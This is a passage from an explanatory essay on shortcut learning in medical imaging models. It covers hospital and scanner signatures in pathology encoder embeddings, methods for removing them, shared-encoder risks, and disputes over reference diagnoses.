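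### Is the learner or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these flaws come less from the data than from biases in the model and the learning algorithm. Their best evidence comes from the fish pictures. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the label-trained network share a design and all learned from ImageNet's photographs, yet the heat maps concentrate on people only for the two self-supervised networks. Cropping is a likely reason, because a person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops, and the network can then match two crops by the person without using the fish.

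The trucks are weaker evidence, because CLIP differed from the others in its training images as well as its training task. In the comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, CLIP and DINO learned from the same 10 million images, yet DINO still depended more on colour and style. This supports the claim that the learner matters, but doesn't show that the data matter less.

In the X-ray example, the data seem to have contributed at least as much to the false positives as the learner did. Every image of COVID-19 came from GitHub. If the NIH collection had included patients with COVID-19, with the same marks in the corner, those marks would have been much less useful to the classifier. Neither the learner nor the data alone explains the errors, because PubMedCLIP made the text prominent and merging the collections made it predictive. In general, the learner largely determines which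 features are easy to use, but whether those features appear to work depends on the data.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Printed text is at least visible to anyone who looks. Hospitals also leave subtler traces on slides through the way they cut, stain and scan tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced a robustness index to measure how strongly these traces shape an encoder's embeddings. For every patch, it takes the 50 nearest neighbours and calculates

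*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts summed over all patches. On 2,000 patches covering five cancers and five hospitals, only one of ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear probe on UNI's embeddings identified the hospital for 95.6% of patches and the cancer type for 71.3%.

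These traces also caused wrong answers. When the neighbours of a patch's Phikon-v2 embedding indicated the wrong cancer, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its version of the index counts only the neighbours for which class and hospital disagree:

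RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number of neighbours of another class from the same hospital. Suppose that, of a patch's 50 neighbours, 22 share both its class and its hospital, 8 share only the class, 18 share only the hospital and 2 share neither. The older index divides the 30 neighbours of the same class by the 40 from the same hospital, which gives 0.75. The newer one divides SO by the sum of SO and OS, which gives 8/26, or about 0.31. The newer index shows more clearly that neighbours sharing only one of the two more often share the hospital than the class.

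All 20 encoders in the PathoROB study had robustness deficits. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, a slide's hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. This is a real example of the imaginary misplaced patch. The encoder's training didn't discourage it from encoding the hospital's signature, and the mistake arose when the classifier used that signature to make a diagnosis.

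Encoders differ in how strongly their embeddings reflect the hospital a slide came from. On slides from a tumour detection dataset, Phikon-v2's embeddings divided first by hospital, while Virchow2's divided first into tumour and normal tissue. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 encoders on three benchmarks and got much the same order each time, which suggests that robustness is a fairly stable property of an encoder. BIFOLD reports that larger encoders with more diverse training data, and those trained with text, did best. But training with text doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), PLIP's embeddings clustered strongly by hospital and KEEP's much less, though both encoders had learned from images with text.

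*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more encouraging results. It studied soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and found that Virchow, TITAN and UNI's successor were fairly robust, especially when the labelled training set included a few slides with varied stains. A hospital's signature in the embeddings is therefore a risk, but whether it causes mistakes depends partly on the examples used to train the final classifier.

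### Removing the signatures

If each scanner shifted the embeddings of all its images by the same amount in the same direction, researchers could subtract the shift. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) finds that a scanner's effect looks like this kind of offset. However, it is difficult to measure the offset without including real differences between patients.

Suppose tumour patches have the value 1 on some axis and normal patches 0. Hospital A's slides are 90% tumour and hospital B's are 10%, so the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. If we subtract each hospital's average, a tumour from A moves to 0.1, a tumour from B to 0.9 and a normal patch from B to −0.1. The tumour from A is now closer to B's normal tissue than to B's tumours, although the two tumours had the same value before the subtraction.

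*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which trains an encoder on a public set of 46 tissue types with 13 stains and seven scanners. The encoder learns to match two images of the same place in the tissue (a positive pair) taken under different stain or scanner conditions. The non-matching images (negatives) for a patch all come from the same condition as its positive, so the encoder can't find the right match by recognising the scanner or the stain. Training adjusts small added components, equal to less than 5% of the encoder's weights.

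The PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. Average results for predicting gene activity and classifying slides also improved for every encoder. But the researchers had used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates the gains in it. Calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, got worse for several encoders.

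Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the encoder unchanged and correct its embeddings. They use slides scanned twice to learn how to predict the scanner's effect on a patch's embedding from other regions of the same slide. The correction reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. Smaller distances should help, but they don't by themselves show that diagnoses improve.

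Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove the scanner's influence feature by feature. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on embeddings of prostate cancer samples. They then trained a linear classifier to tell two scanning conditions apart and used its weights to find the features that differed most between them. They set those features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

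On four sets of samples prepared in unfamiliar ways, the average AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.622, and on one of the four it fell from 0.605 to 0.586. The gain required deleting 3,500 of the 3,840 features, many of which probably had little to do with the scanner. Some of the gain may come from having fewer features to overfit. On familiar samples, deleting 256 features worked best, so someone would need to know how unfamiliar the next hospital's slides are before choosing how many to delete.

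All these methods rely on a person's judgement that scanner and stain don't matter. This is the same kind of teaching as choosing augmentations, except that it uses differences between real scanners instead of artificial colour changes.

### Shortcuts in systems trained with labels

Labels don't prevent shortcuts. Su-In Lee's group found that several systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). Julia Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a commercial skin cancer classifier mistook far more harmless moles for melanoma when a doctor had marked the skin beside them with a surgical pen. The share it classified correctly fell from about 84% to 46%.

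Label-trained systems can also miss subtypes that have no label of their own. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 for those without one, whom a doctor most needs to find. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, so the overall AUC hid the difference. Grouping without labels might have separated the two, just as it picked out the "transitional" form of mesothelioma that official diagnoses had probably missed.

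Labels give researchers more ways to find such flaws. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) found and reduced shortcuts in three types of network on four medical datasets, some with natural shortcuts and others with artificial ones.

### Errors peculiar to missing categories

Both kinds of system take shortcuts, so shortcuts don't depend on the absence of categories, but that absence removes one way of correcting them. If a few of the training X-rays show healthy patients with the text that usually accompanies COVID-19, a label-trained network that relies on the text gets those cases wrong, and training shifts its weights away from the text. D2Neighbors could not have learned this way that fine noise is irrelevant, because its training included no defects and so no case in which noise led to a wrong answer.

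Misnaming is another error that depends on missing categories, as when a pathologist calls a cluster "stroma" although some of its tiles contain tumour. A classifier trained with labels can't make this mistake because its outputs have names from the start.

Groups can also be too coarse or too fine for a purpose that nobody had stated when the algorithm formed them. If a cluster joins two cancers that need different drugs, an oncologist will count that as an error, but a researcher who only wants to separate cancer from fat won't. Labels set the purpose in advance, so a system trained on them can be judged by whether it serves that purpose.

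### One encoder, many uses

A flaw in a foundation model can affect every classifier built on it, rather than a single task as in an ordinary classifier. This also weakens the common safeguard of comparing the outputs of several systems. If three independent systems each miss 10% of tumours, all three will miss about one tumour in 1,000. If they share an encoder and a flaw in it causes the misses, all three will miss one tumour in ten.

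Kauffmann and colleagues therefore argue for repairing the encoder itself, since otherwise each classifier's developer has to find and fix the same flaw. But a repair's side effects also spread, so SPECTRA's worse calibration would reach every classifier built on the altered encoders. A feature that misleads one classifier may also be essential to another. Text in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant to pneumonia, but a program that checks whether a technician has labelled left and right correctly has to read it.

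An encoder that serves many purposes can't discard everything irrelevant to one of them, because another may need it. It seems more practical to remove what no medical use requires, such as the scanner's signature, and to test each classifier separately for reliance on the rest. Results should be given separately for each hospital, scanner and group of patients, because an average can hide differences, as with the two X-ray collections or the anomaly detectors that raised more false alarms in men and older people.

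### When the diagnosis itself is in dispute

All these counts of mismatches assume that the reference standard is right. Joann Elmore and colleagues tested this assumption in 2015 by sending breast biopsies to 115 pathologists and comparing their diagnoses with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel in 96% of readings of invasive cancer but only 48% of readings of atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. They called the tissue benign without atypia in about 35% of the atypia readings and something more serious in the remaining 17%. If a system groups an atypical patch with benign tissue, its grouping might match roughly a third of the pathologists' readings. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* notes that a pathologist may also disagree with her own earlier reading.

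Disagreement over a diagnosis is more fundamental than disagreement over a tumour's outline, because it concerns whether there is a cancer at all. Sometimes experts change the category itself. Until 2016, pathologists classed a certain thyroid tumour as a carcinoma even when a capsule enclosed it completely and it had invaded nothing. An international group led by Yuri Nikiforov then reviewed 109 patients with such tumours, all of whom were alive and free of disease after at least ten years, and removed "carcinoma" from the name. If an encoder had grouped 20 of these tumours with benign ones, it would have had 20 mismatches before the change and none after it, even though the encoder and the tissue were the same.

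Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Hyeong Sik Ahn and colleagues reported in 2014 that, after ultrasound screening became common in South Korea, doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at fifteen times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it had hardly changed. Most of the additional patients probably had cancer by any pathologist's standard, and many had surgery they didn't need.

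A system that found every one of those cancers would have no training failure and no mismatch, yet it would contribute to harm. A system that grouped the slow-growing ones with benign tissue would have many mismatches but might spare people an operation. That wouldn't make it a better judge of cancer than the pathologists, because it might have grouped the lesions by size or stain, and it would then group dangerous tumours with benign tissue too.

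In 2019, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued that training on pathologists' labels cannot solve this problem, because the labels record how a lesion looks to a pathologist, not what it will do. They suggested adding a third category for lesions on which pathologists disagree. This would at least stop researchers from scoring a disputed case as a mistake. Long-term outcomes would be a better standard, and HPL's clusters for lung cancer predicted relapse to some extent. But surgeons remove most lesions that pathologists call cancer, and once a lesion is removed, nobody can observe whether it would have spread.
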